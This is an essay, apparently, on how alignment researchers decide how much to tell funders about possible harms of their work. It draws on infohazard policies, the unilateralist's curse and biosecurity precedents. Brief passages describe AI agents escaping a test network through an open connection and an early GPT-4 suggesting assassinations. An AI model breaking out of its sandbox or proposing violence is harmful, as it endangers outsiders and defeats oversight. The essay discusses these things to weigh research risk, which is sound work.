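# Telling funders about the potential harms of alignment research, and how such research should be reviewed for safety

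## What a funding proposal says about harm, and why saying it can be risky

Alignment research is technical work on getting artificial intelligence (AI) systems to act as their developers intend. AI companies and universities do much of it. Foundations and government programmes pay for other parts, including work by independent researchers, who have no laboratory or university behind them and so usually lack an ethics board or security team. Some of this research could itself cause harm by making AI systems more powerful, helping someone misuse them, or going wrong while it is under way. Researchers applying for funding therefore have to decide how much to write about such harm. Funders need to know about a risk to weigh it, but a written description can reach other people, and for some projects the danger lies in the description itself.

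How hard the choice is depends on the project, as two invented ones show.

Project A develops a method for reading a neural network's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode what it has learned. The researcher wants to use the method to catch models that conceal what they are doing. While developing it, she notices that it also shows which training examples the network has stopped learning from. A developer who dropped those examples could train an equally good model for less money. To warn a funder about this, she has to explain roughly that much, and a competent engineer who read the warning could start work on it the same week.

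Project B tests AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, running commands and sending requests over a network. The researcher places the agents in an imitation of a company's computer system and checks whether they follow their instructions. If he leaves a connection open by mistake, the agents could reach strangers' computers. AI companies reported accidents of this kind more than once in 2026. Describing this risk in the proposal gives an attacker nothing useful, and it might prompt someone at the funder to ask about the connection.

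### Information hazards, capabilities externalities and dual-use research

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Forum writers shorten the term to "infohazard", and some say "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information. Three of the paper's types matter for a grant application. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard can arise even from public knowledge, because someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, and discussing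 the most worrying ones shortens the search.

Project A carries an idea hazard, so its researcher gains little by withholding her code if she explains the harm in plain words. Even if a similar idea had already been published, there would still be an attention hazard. However, Bostrom thinks that in many cases people should proceed as though the hazard did not exist, because the information's benefits far outweigh its harms. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can convince an adversary that it is valuable.

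Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for the side effect that worries Project A's researcher. A researcher who wants to raise a model's score on some measure of safety, such as its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, can raise that score alone or raise it by making the model better at nearly everything. The general improvement is the externality. For example, a model can become more truthful by becoming more honest or by becoming more accurate, and accuracy is a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that added capability has a mixed effect on safety, so safety researchers should measure it and report it alongside the safety gain.

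Dual-use research is research whose results can be used both to protect and to harm. The term has a long history in biology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) explains that the same facts about a pandemic pathogen help people who develop countermeasures and people who want a weapon. The paper finds no clear line between the dangerous part of biology and the rest. It also says the danger depends partly on who has the information, since a fact may be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in those of a lone terrorist who lacks the equipment to use it.

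These terms overlap but have different meanings. Project A is dual-use research with a capabilities externality, and a description of its harm is an information hazard. Project B could do serious damage, which can be described without creating an information hazard.

### Three ways in which alignment research can do harm

Capability gains are the most disputed of the possible harms. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) lists several ways alignment work could speed up AI development. A safer model is often more useful, and it earns its developer money for the next model. Insights from alignment research can also be used directly to make models more capable. One example it cites is a 2023 paper on letting models handle longer inputs, which states that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what goes on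 inside a network. Guest and colleagues still doubt that such accidental contributions matter much, given how many people are deliberately trying to build more capable systems.

Researchers argued on alignment forums about whether publishing interpretability research could advance capabilities. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post about two capability papers that drew on interpretability findings, concludes that the papers will probably not bring advanced AI much closer, but that the downsides of publishing deserve more weight than its author used to give them. One reader replied that the example should not change anyone's view much in either direction. In the comments on another post, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a participant said the answer depends on how good the tools become. The participant argued that interpretability had almost no effect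 on capabilities because it still explained so little, but any tools that explained enough to make a model safe would also explain enough to make it more capable.

Newer results give that conditional view some support. In *From Insight to Action*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built something close to Project A, with the declared aim of improving training. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find features that are active on most examples of a task. They then amplified each feature to see whether the model's answers improved, kept the most helpful ones, and chose the training examples that activated those features most strongly. On a mathematics test, the small model Gemma-2-2B scored 37.8 after training on half of the data, against 32.2 after training on all of it. With two larger models the advantage was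 less than a point: 45.8 against 45.0, and 61.1 against 60.8. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) is more positive about the field and reports that interpretability has brought noticeable gains in training efficiency, in some cases from updating less than one per cent of a model. So the kind of harm that Project A's researcher fears is real, but on Shi and colleagues' figures it looks modest for all but the smallest model.

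Misuse of findings requires someone with bad intentions. A researcher who lists ways around a chatbot's refusals so that developers can block them also shows misusers how to get past those refusals. Alignment techniques can help a misuser too. Guest and colleagues recount how OpenAI first tuned GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to decline harmful requests. When a tester of the earlier version posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating specific leaders of the field, whom it named. OpenAI never meant to release that version, but the episode shows that training a model to follow its user better can also make it more dangerous.

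Accidents during the work can cause harm without a rival developer or a misuser. In Project B, for example, any harm would occur while the experiment runs, and the researcher could cause it without publishing anything.

Guest and colleagues describe other dangers that don't fit well under any of these headings. For instance, alignment work may give people a false sense of security, or make a system just safe enough that its developer releases it too early. An applicant can usually discuss such effects freely, because the discussion contains nothing a reader could misuse.

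### Four levels of detail in a harm description

In a proposal's harm description, the applicant states what could go wrong. The applicant can stop at any of four levels of detail: the existence of a hazard, its kind and severity, its mechanism (how the research would lead to the harm), and the working detail someone would need to cause or reproduce the harm.

| Level | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
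| A hazard exists | "The method has a possible downside that I would prefer to discuss in person." | "The tests carry some risk to outsiders." |
| Kind and severity | A capability gain: training might become noticeably cheaper | Accidental intrusion into other people's computers |
| Mechanism | The readings show which training examples a developer can drop | An agent gets out through a connection that someone forgot to close |
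| Working detail | Code, settings, the parts of the network to read | Network plan, the agents' permissions, the procedure for stopping a run |

The applicant for Project B can include every level of detail in the table, leaving out only passwords and the like, and each added level makes the proposal easier to check. For Project A, disclosure becomes much more dangerous when the applicant goes from naming the kind of harm to describing its mechanism. Lewis and colleagues point out that many harms require several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous to reveal. This explains the increase in danger, because the hardest piece in Project A is the link between the readings and cheaper training, and the rest is ordinary engineering.

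The upper levels also carry some risk for Project A. Its proposal has to describe the reading method so that the funder can judge it, and a reader who knows the method and is told that it could make training cheaper may work out how. Even if the proposal doesn't mention the harm, a clever reviewer might infer it from the method.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a forum essay on biological risk, draw a similar line between conceptual ideas and implementation details. They also distinguish bad actors from careless ones. A terrorist group may already have the idea and need the working details, while a careless laboratory may have all the skills but never have thought of the experiment. Like the careless laboratory, the engineer whom Project A's researcher should worry about means no harm, but would welcome a cheaper training run.

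Scientists have differed in how much detail they disclose publicly about a hazard. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who announced an apparently new type of botulinum toxin in 2013. The researchers said what the hazard was and how serious it was, but withheld the toxin's genetic sequence, with the journal's consent, because no antitoxin existed. Withholding it also limited how many laboratories could work on a remedy, and when other groups did obtain strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original claim.

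AI papers supply milder cases. Hendrycks and Mazeika drew up the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for safety researchers to analyse their own papers, and some researchers now publish answers of this sort. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) describes a kind of harm and its gravity in general terms, saying that better reward modelling, the part of training in which a system learns what people approve of, may bring further capability gains and hasten existential risk. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) grants that later work on making AI systems meet its standards could improve capabilities, which its authors think is true of all research focused on evaluation. It also states, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can infer from this that such ideas probably existed, but not what they were.

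The four levels measure how much an applicant says. Who sees it is a separate choice that needs to be handled separately. The disclosure ladder in Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also has four rungs, but they set how widely and how soon researchers release code, data and results.

### The many readers behind "the funder"

Applicants talk about telling the funder as if the funder were one person. Funders use different forms and protect the answers in different ways, but a typical route for Project A might be as follows.

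The researcher fills in a foundation's online form, and her text goes into a database, perhaps one that a software company runs for the foundation. The staff member who reads it does not specialize in network internals, so he asks two colleagues and writes a summary for the committee that decides. He then looks for outside reviewers. The people best able to judge the method work on similar ones, some of them at companies that train large models. The foundation likes the proposal but can pay only half, so it sends the file to a possible co-funder, whose own staff and reviewers read it. The foundation then lists the grant on its website, with a title, a sum and a few lines that an employee has adapted from the application. By then a dozen people whom the researcher did not choose may have read the warning about cheap training, and a careless edit could make it public.

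There is a sensible reason to include each of these readers. Guest and colleagues, who wrote for governments and foundations, urge funders to consult outside experts on what an alignment project would mainly do. They also want applicants to explain in detail why a project reduces risk, and critics to challenge that explanation. Their concern is that a researcher whose real interest is capabilities can present the work as safety research, and a funder who reads only the applicant's account may not notice. Project B benefits from having more reviewers, since the fifth may be the one who asks about the open connection. For Project A, each added reader brings some extra scrutiny but also some extra exposure. A standard grant process has no obvious way to share an idea with only one key researcher, though Crawford and colleagues observe that, for some ideas, doing so captures almost all the benefit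 of sharing and avoids most of the risk.

### Telling, publishing and doing

Much of the argument about hazardous research conflates the questions of what to tell funders, what to publish, and whether to do the work at all. The answers can differ within a single project. Project B's researcher can tell the funder everything and publish everything, but should not start until someone has checked the isolation. Project A's researcher might give the funder an outline, publish the part that detects concealment, and keep the training trick to herself. She might also decide that the project is not worth its side effect, in which case the other two questions no longer arise.

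Whether an experiment should be done is a separate question from whether its results should be published. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. As Lewis and colleagues recount, much of the debate was about whether the paper should have been published. Another group from the same institution argued that the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment, an objection that would have applied even if the journal had refused the paper. Lewis and colleagues want scientists to consider the hazard before the work begins wherever they can foresee it. Researchers apply for grants at that stage, and for an independent researcher the application may be the only occasion on which anyone else considers whether the work should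 happen.

Arguments about publishing also do not apply well to telling funders. A commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* defended publication because few people study interpretability and many work on capabilities, so spreading the results helps the smaller field more. That is a reason to share results with researchers who will build on them, which a grant officer will not do. The usual argument against publishing, that capabilities researchers will read the paper, applies to a funder only to the extent that its staff and reviewers include such researchers or talk to them.

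## The case for leaving the harms out

The argument for leaving harms out of a funding proposal grew out of an argument against publishing. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argues that basically any idea, insight or result about AI may be dangerous if it spreads, and that researchers should discuss them only in private with alignment researchers they trust. Leake does not discuss grant applications, but an applicant who accepts the argument has reason to think that ideas could also spread through a funder's application form.

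### Why any insight might be dangerous

Leake argues that the people trying to build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, outnumber those trying to build a safe one, have far more resources, and face an easier task. A published idea reaches both groups, so Leake thinks a researcher should ask which one it helps more, and expects the answer to be the first group nearly every time. One reason is that a developer who gets a few details of a safe design wrong ends up with a powerful system that is not safe. Leake also suggests, more tentatively, that people who think carefully about alignment may need outside ideas less than their rivals do.

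On this view, most excuses for publishing fail. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public still brings it to people who had overlooked it, and even a small push in the wrong direction does harm. Leake also denies that a warning label helps, because telling people which ideas are frighteningly powerful directs them to those ideas. A harm description is such a label. In Project A, it would mark a method for catching deceptive models as a way to cut training costs.

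Readers objected in the comments. One assumed that capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and that both groups are equally able. On those assumptions, if every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capabilities progress would speed up by less than a tenth, while ending publication might halve the pace of safety work. Another replied that some safety results have had an outsized effect, such as training on human ratings, which helped OpenAI turn its text predictors into a useful product.

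Other critics said that machine learning researchers have plenty of ideas but don't know which ones work. This weakens the case for silence about many proposals, since applicants usually write them before running the experiments. The criticism applies less to Project A's researcher, because she has already seen the effect. But Shi and colleagues have since published evidence that a similar method works, so her silence now prevents less harm than it once would have.

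### How the risk grows with each reader

When it published its internal infohazard policy in 2022, the alignment company Conjecture gave a numerical reason for sharing secrets with few people. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable, and to 4% if each is 90% reliable.

The same calculation applies to the people who read a grant application. If each of n readers leaks with probability p, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The values of p below are illustrative.

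| Chance that each reader leaks | 5 readers | 12 readers | 40 readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 87% |

The formula assumes that readers leak independently, which is not quite true of colleagues. If they share the same habits, good or bad, leaks tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one is lower than the table gives for the same p. That chance can never exceed n times p, however the readers influence one another, so for 40 readers at 1% it is at most 40%. A break-in at the funder's database is a separate risk that exists even if every reader is discreet.

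Readers also differ in how likely they are to leak. If four readers each have a 1% chance of leaking and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is 23%, so choosing the fifth reader well matters more than dropping two of the others. Conjecture pointed out that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking each year, five readers have roughly a 40% chance of at least one leak over a decade.

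A reviewer may infer Project A's training trick from the method alone, so the applicant should count only the risk that her warning adds. A leak does damage only if it reaches someone who believes it, can use it and would not have found it soon anyway.

### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture limited its policy to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. This includes code, techniques and theories that make training faster. It also includes the fact that Conjecture has used, or would like to use, a faster technique that others have published, because revealing this would draw attention to it.

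Conjecture's policy classes every project as secret, private or public. For a secret project, an access document names each person who knows about it and lists any facts they may share more widely. Members of a private project may discuss it within named groups, such as the staff of another alignment organisation, but may not post about it on forums. Anyone may hear about a public project. Conjecture applied these levels to whole projects where it could, because people can keep track of a few large secrets more easily than a hundred small ones.

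When a project starts at Conjecture, its leader meets an "infohazard coordinator", a role held by the company's head, Connor Leahy. They discuss what information the project covers, where it already exists and who knows it, and then choose a level of secrecy. Anyone can ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Conjecture wanted secrecy from the start for any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably advance capabilities.

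A member who wants to let someone else into a secret project speaks to the leader first and then tells the other members, any of whom may object. The coordinator settles objections and can veto a choice even if everyone agrees on it. All the members and the coordinator must agree before a secret project can become a private one. Publication requires the consent of every member and of a strong majority of a panel of trusted outsiders, which Conjecture was still recruiting when it released the policy.

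Conjecture asked staff to sign non-disclosure agreements and said it would immediately dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including senior leaders. The coordinator would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or the next person in line would if the coordinator was the suspect. Conjecture treated honest mistakes differently, partly so that staff would report them quickly. Between organisations, it relied mostly on reputation, which it thought was a strong enough sanction in such a small field.

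Conjecture's secrecy rules do not fit a grant form well. Conjecture told staff to pass on secrets by word of mouth where possible, to beware of shared documents that preserve deleted text, and usually to avoid even implying that a hazard exists. A researcher who followed that advice on the form for Project A would not even write that the method has a possible downside she would prefer to discuss in person. She could not lie about it, though, because Conjecture wanted staff to admit, if asked directly, that they were withholding something and to explain why. The rules also allow outsiders on the access list for a secret, so she could add a single grant officer by name.

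Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter and to write better guidelines after some months of use. It does not appear to have reported how that went, so the rules show what one company thought necessary, but not whether they prevented leaks or how much they slowed the research.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that mainly did technical alignment research until about 2022, made most of its work secret by default. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit for safety.

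MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about intelligent systems with precise ones, and it could not predict where a new concept would lead. It compared the possibilities to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks the error in a computer's calculations without making them faster, so publishing a discovery like that would carry no risk of speeding up AI. Probability theory alone cannot identify a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the machine learning that can. If a theory of alignment resembled probability theory, publishing it might advance capabilities in unforeseen ways, and MIRI thought it might take a very long time to find out.

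Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Many had noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. The policy let them have an idea first and judge its danger before sharing it widely. A funder who wants a complete list of possible harms before the work begins requires researchers to judge the danger first, which could lead them to avoid such ideas again.

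In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the closed project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. He did not blame secrecy, but outsiders can hardly judge the cause because MIRI disclosed so little of the work.

MIRI (2024) later put policy and communications ahead of research because it doubted that technical work could succeed in time. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described its newer work as raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. The old worry about spreading dangerous research has survived in another form. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would have member states restrict research that contributes to frontier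 AI, drawing on their experience with nuclear and chemical weapons, and check that researchers were not working on restricted topics. This would limit dangerous research by letting outsiders see more of what researchers do, whereas leaving the harms out of an application lets them see less.

### Paying for work the funder cannot see

A funder who does not know about a harm cannot weigh it against the benefits. MIRI itself predicted in 2018 that donors would find it harder to tell whether its hidden work deserved support. Defenders of secrecy can reply that funders should back people based on their record instead of their plans. For a time, donors supported MIRI without seeing most of its research. In 2020, MIRI reported $4.38 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors.

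When MIRI (2025) posted its appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter said that withholding work might suit large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter asked MIRI to report the hours spent, the type of project, whether it was still running and any effect it had had.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that fear of spreading capabilities was not the reason MIRI published no complete list of its outputs and budget. He said MIRI was appealing to donors willing to fund varied experiments, many of which would fail, and that donors who wanted a specific known product should give it less money. The commenter asked how anyone could then tell the successes from the failures. Sabien named a book and a body of published research on the theory of agents as successes, and a large research push in 2020 and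 2021 as a failure. Both successes were public, which suggests that a record depends heavily on work people can see.

Newcomers have no such record. MIRI had published for years before it made its research private, and it said the change had become workable partly because money was less of a bottleneck than before. Money may be the main bottleneck for an independent researcher making a first application. She also cannot build a record from work she keeps to herself, but Leake found no infrastructure for sharing such research privately and therefore recommends not sharing it.

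A members-only website might not help a cautious applicant much. A commenter on *Publishing alignment research and infohazards* doubted that any vetting or security could keep out a determined government, so the only outsiders to get the secrets might be the most capable and dangerous ones. The same doubt applies to a foundation's database, which gives her another reason to say little about potential harms.

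A funder can use a researcher's past papers to judge whether she does good research, but even a long record is weaker evidence of whether she notices dangers, especially if she leaves them out of her papers.

The harm done by not telling a funder depends on what the funder would do with the information. Suppose Project A's warning would go to five readers, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, adding at most about five percentage points to the risk that the trick gets out. Telling them is still safer if there is more than a 5% chance that the funder would prevent an equally harmful release. A researcher who already intends to keep the trick to herself leaves the funder less to prevent, so her silence does less harm than it would if she planned to publish everything. But if neither she nor a researcher who plans to publish mentions the harm, the funder cannot tell their proposals apart.

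### Who may call an idea dangerous

Researchers who confide in each other will sometimes disagree about whether an idea is dangerous. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that alignment researchers keep quiet about anything a colleague considers hazardous, even if they think the colleague is wrong. Nobody knows whose picture of AI risk is right. If everyone repeats whatever seems harmless to them, either the truly dangerous ideas will leak along with the rest, or researchers will stop confiding in anyone who doesn't already agree with them.

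The obvious problem is that anyone could then forbid discussion of anything. The post gives the example of a stranger who insists that nobody ever mention birds. The post therefore makes an exception for ideas that people already knew or later discover through their own research.

A reader objected that the rule still seemed to give a veto to anyone who was worried. If Alice describes her research and Bob, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it dangerous, the reader saw no reason for the listener to defer to Bob. The author replied that Bob had no veto, because the listener owes the duty only to the person who shared the idea. The final version also had a time limit, under which the listener must keep the idea secret until the date they would have learned it without the worried person.

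This answers the objection about Bob, but a funder would still have trouble with the rule. Suppose Project A's researcher explains her trick to a grant officer on these terms. The officer thinks she exaggerates the danger and wants a second opinion from someone who understands network internals. He cannot ask for one without her permission, so she controls who checks her claim. The post also acknowledges that hearing a secret can steer the listener's own research until he rediscovers the idea and wrongly believes he came up with it independently. A reviewer who works on similar methods is especially likely to do this.

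Conjecture's rules give more people a veto, since every member of a project must agree before it becomes public. Requiring unanimity prevents the unilateralist's curse, in which several people can each release something alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. But it lets the most worried member decide instead, and that person's fears may be no better founded than the optimist's hopes. For a grant application, a veto over publication is less of a problem than a veto over review, because a paper can wait, but a funder has to decide whether to pay for the work.

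### Why the case does not carry over to accidents

Leake and Conjecture were concerned with ideas that help people build more capable AI. Of the two projects, only Project A contains such an idea.

An early 2025 restatement of the case, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, warns that developers may train future models on public descriptions of harmful AI behaviour, and that this could make the behaviour more likely. Its author thinks most such discussion can stay public and advises secrecy only for threats that are new, hard to think of or especially horrific. Even for these, the author recommends privately telling people who are well placed to act. The author also notes that greater secrecy would leave researchers outside the main organisations with less access to the latest thinking about risk.

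Project B's risk is none of those things, and its funder is in a good position to act. So even under this advice, the researcher should describe the open connection.

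## The case for telling the funder everything, or the public too

Someone who believes in full disclosure would have Project A's researcher, too, use her proposal to describe the harm in enough detail for the funder to understand how the training trick works.

### What the funder needs to know, and why

A funder who pays for a project shares responsibility for what comes of it. If Project A makes training cheaper, the foundation's money helped bring that about, and the foundation cannot have agreed to the risk if nobody mentioned it. The foundation can also say no, unlike most of the people a project might harm, such as the strangers whose computers Project B's agents might reach.

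This argument alone does not justify full disclosure. The foundation does not need to learn the technique to knowingly accept a capability gain that might make training noticeably cheaper, just as a patient can agree to an operation without learning to perform it.

Funders need to know how a project could cause harm because the applicant may have misjudged this. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2018) discusses a team that built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from purchased DNA fragments. The team published its methods, and news articles spelled out their implications for anyone who wanted to make a dangerous virus. Esvelt thinks that other experts could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits if they had known of the plan. The team might have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without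 saying where it came from. Researchers who wanted to practise assembling large viruses could have chosen one of similar size without a deadly relative. Reviewers told only that the project carried some risk could not have made either suggestion.

Applicants also need the money, which makes them poor judges of whether their projects are too dangerous to fund. *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* recommends that scientists, medical experts and ethicists with no conflict of interest should review experiments that carry pandemic risks.

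University biologists already get some outside scrutiny from biosafety committees, which Esvelt credits with preventing countless errors that never became public. An independent alignment researcher's only outside check may be the funder's review, which may not be very thorough. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays stipends to many independent researchers, received about 90 applications a month in early 2023. A grant officer working at that pace is unlikely to discover a harm that the applicant left out.

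### The unilateralist's curse among funders

If one funder rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another. This exposes funders to the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives the curse from a simple model.

Suppose that N funders receive the same proposal, and each will pay for it if it estimates the project's value to be above zero. The true value is V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each funder's estimate equals V* plus a random error d, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. A funder approves a harmful project when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). If the errors are independent, all N funders reject the project with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that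 at least one approves it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V*)^N.

The problem in this model arises because the outcome depends on the highest of several estimates. It arises even though nobody is selfish and the funders are as likely to estimate too low as too high.

If V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single funder has a 16% chance of approving the project. The chance that at least one funder approves it is about 50% with four funders and 58% with five.

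If the applicant leaves out the harm, the project appears to be worth +0.5. A single funder then has a 69% chance of approving it, and the chance that at least one of five funders approves it is 99.7%. If the applicant tells only four of the five about the harm, that chance is still 85%.

Independent errors are a strong assumption, because funders of alignment research read the same forums and often consult the same experts. If their errors are correlated, five funders behave more like one. The table shows results from the same model for different degrees of correlation.

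| Who decides | Chance of approval if the harm is disclosed | Chance if it is left out |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 69% |
| Any of five, errors independent | 58% | 99.7% |
| Any of five, correlation of 0.5 | 41% | 94% |
| Any of five, errors identical | 16% | 69% |

Correlation between funders' judgements weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes their agreement less informative. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on a subject from the same guru. The majority view then reflects one person's judgement, and the number of people who hold it makes it look better supported than it is. Agreement among five foundations that all asked the same adviser is misleading in a similar way.

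As one remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority vote among everyone who could act. If the applicant has disclosed the harm, five funders with independent errors vote to approve the project only 3% of the time. If she has left it out, they approve it 83% of the time, which is worse than the 69% for one funder deciding alone. Voting cancels errors that differ from funder to funder, but an omission misleads all of them in the same direction. Consultation among funders therefore depends on honest proposals.

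A funder can also protect itself without talking to anyone, by setting a higher bar for projects that other funders could pay for too. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for a case in which the true values of projects also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Four funders do best if each approves only projects it estimates to be worth at least 1. This reduces the chance that any of them approves the project worth −1 from 50% to 9%. But they will also turn down some good projects, and each needs to know roughly how many others might pay. An applicant can help by listing the other funders she has approached.

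The same selection can happen before anyone applies. Several researchers may think of the same project, and those who judge it harmful will drop it. The researcher who applies is then likely to be the one with the most favorable view of the project, which is another reason for the funder to ask how she reached that view.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted against the prevailing view, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, have often done great good. The post argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, so a principle that tells them to defer to the group would only slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the curse may have done more good than harm when other forces discouraged independent action. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues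 with access presumably disapproved.

This objection counts more against giving funders a veto over one another than against telling them about harms. A funder who learns about Project A's trick can still decide that the other four funders are too timid and pay for the work. One commenter on the post recommended that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and a funder needs the facts to do either well.

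Another commenter pointed out that the model assumes everyone is pursuing the common good. If a funder approves a project out of self-interest or because it has different values, the funder's estimate may contain no error for the others to correct.

### A shared database, or someone to ask

Funders argued about the curse in 2023, when Nonlinear announced a programme that would show each application to more than 50 funders. A grant officer at Open Philanthropy objected that some projects go unfunded because they are harmful, and that an applicant who asks enough funders will eventually find one who says yes. In her experience, a substantial fraction of rejected projects, though far from all, seemed likely to do more harm than good.

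The programme's organiser replied that the programme might reduce the problem by letting funders discuss applicants. Anyone tempted by a project could then see why others had turned it down. Without such a system, a small donor usually doesn't know what the large foundations thought. Some participants also distrusted the grant officer's argument, because they believed people had used it to concentrate decisions in a small group with no great record of being right.

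Others doubted that funders would write useful warnings in a shared database. The reason for a rejection is often personal. For instance, the funder may like the idea but distrust the applicant. If 50 funders can read that comment, the applicant may well hear of it. Grant officers also stop evaluating a proposal once they are sure it isn't good enough to fund, usually long before they are sure it is harmful. To warn others responsibly, they would have to keep investigating a project they had already rejected, and they would risk making an enemy. A database that recorded only rejections would avoid the extra work, but it would not distinguish dangerous projects from uninteresting ones.

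Funders could also give the warnings too much weight. The most worried party would then decide, as under Conjecture's unanimity rule, and Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. With the same size of error as before, at least one of five funders would mistakenly judge a project worth +1 to be harmful 58% of the time. If one bad comment were enough to deter the other funders, those projects would go unfunded.

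One participant suggested replacing the database with a trusted third party who would know which proposals funders had rejected. A funder considering a project could ask whether anyone had turned it down, and the third party would put the two funders in touch. They could then speak frankly in private, and funders with a taste for risk would not receive a list of every rejected proposal.

A private query would suit Project A better than a warning sent to every funder. If 50 funders each had one reader, and each reader had a 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39%. A private query would reveal the warning to two or three people, and the third party would not need to know the mechanism. However, asking is voluntary, and the careless funder the others most need to reach is probably the least likely to ask.

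Another participant proposed that three randomly chosen evaluators screen each application before it went to the whole network. If all three thought it harmful, the network would not receive it, and a two-to-one split could send it to a second panel. In the model above, three evaluators would unanimously stop the project worth −1 in 60% of cases if they knew about the harm, and in 3% if they did not. The same participant also considered keeping a running anonymous tally of whether funders who read a proposal rated it helpful or harmful. The network would withdraw the proposal if the ratings were bad enough, but an overoptimistic funder might read it before then.

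### Publishing plans before the work starts

Some scientists think telling funders is not enough. In a forum discussion about biosecurity, the field that works to prevent pandemics and biological attacks, participants complained that too few people would talk openly about specific threats. They said newcomers so lacked information that they deferred to a major funder's judgement without being able to examine its reasons. If only the funder knows a project's risks, outsiders cannot tell whether it weighed them well.

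Esvelt, who helped invent gene drives, has argued that researchers working on them should make their plans public. An altered gene normally passes to about half of an organism's offspring. A gene drive includes the instructions for CRISPR, a molecular tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, and uses CRISPR to copy itself into the matching chromosome from the other parent. Nearly all the offspring can then inherit the change, which may spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria.

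Esvelt's main argument in *How transparent should gene drive research be?* (2018) is about consent. He points out that patients can refuse a drug that a company develops in secret, but nobody can opt out of a gene drive that alters the wildlife around them. Early decisions in the laboratory shape what scientists eventually release, so people who hear about it only at the end have lost their say in those decisions.

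Esvelt also thinks openness leads to better research. In the Mice Against Ticks project, his group proposed releasing mice with inherited immunity to a tick-borne disease on islands, without a gene drive. The researchers changed the design several times in response to concerns residents raised at town meetings. In a 2016 interview with the radio programme On the Media, he said he wanted even people who object to altering nature on principle to look for flaws in his plans. If they found a danger that his group could not remove, the project would have to stop.

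Esvelt supports his case with a calculation. If a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria cases, and secrecy had a 1% chance of turning the public against it and delaying approval by ten years, secrecy would lead to an expected 10 million avoidable cases, 25,000 of them fatal. The 1% is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any chance that openness causes harm. If a project's plan could help someone do damage, an equally small chance of that happening might outweigh the benefit of openness.

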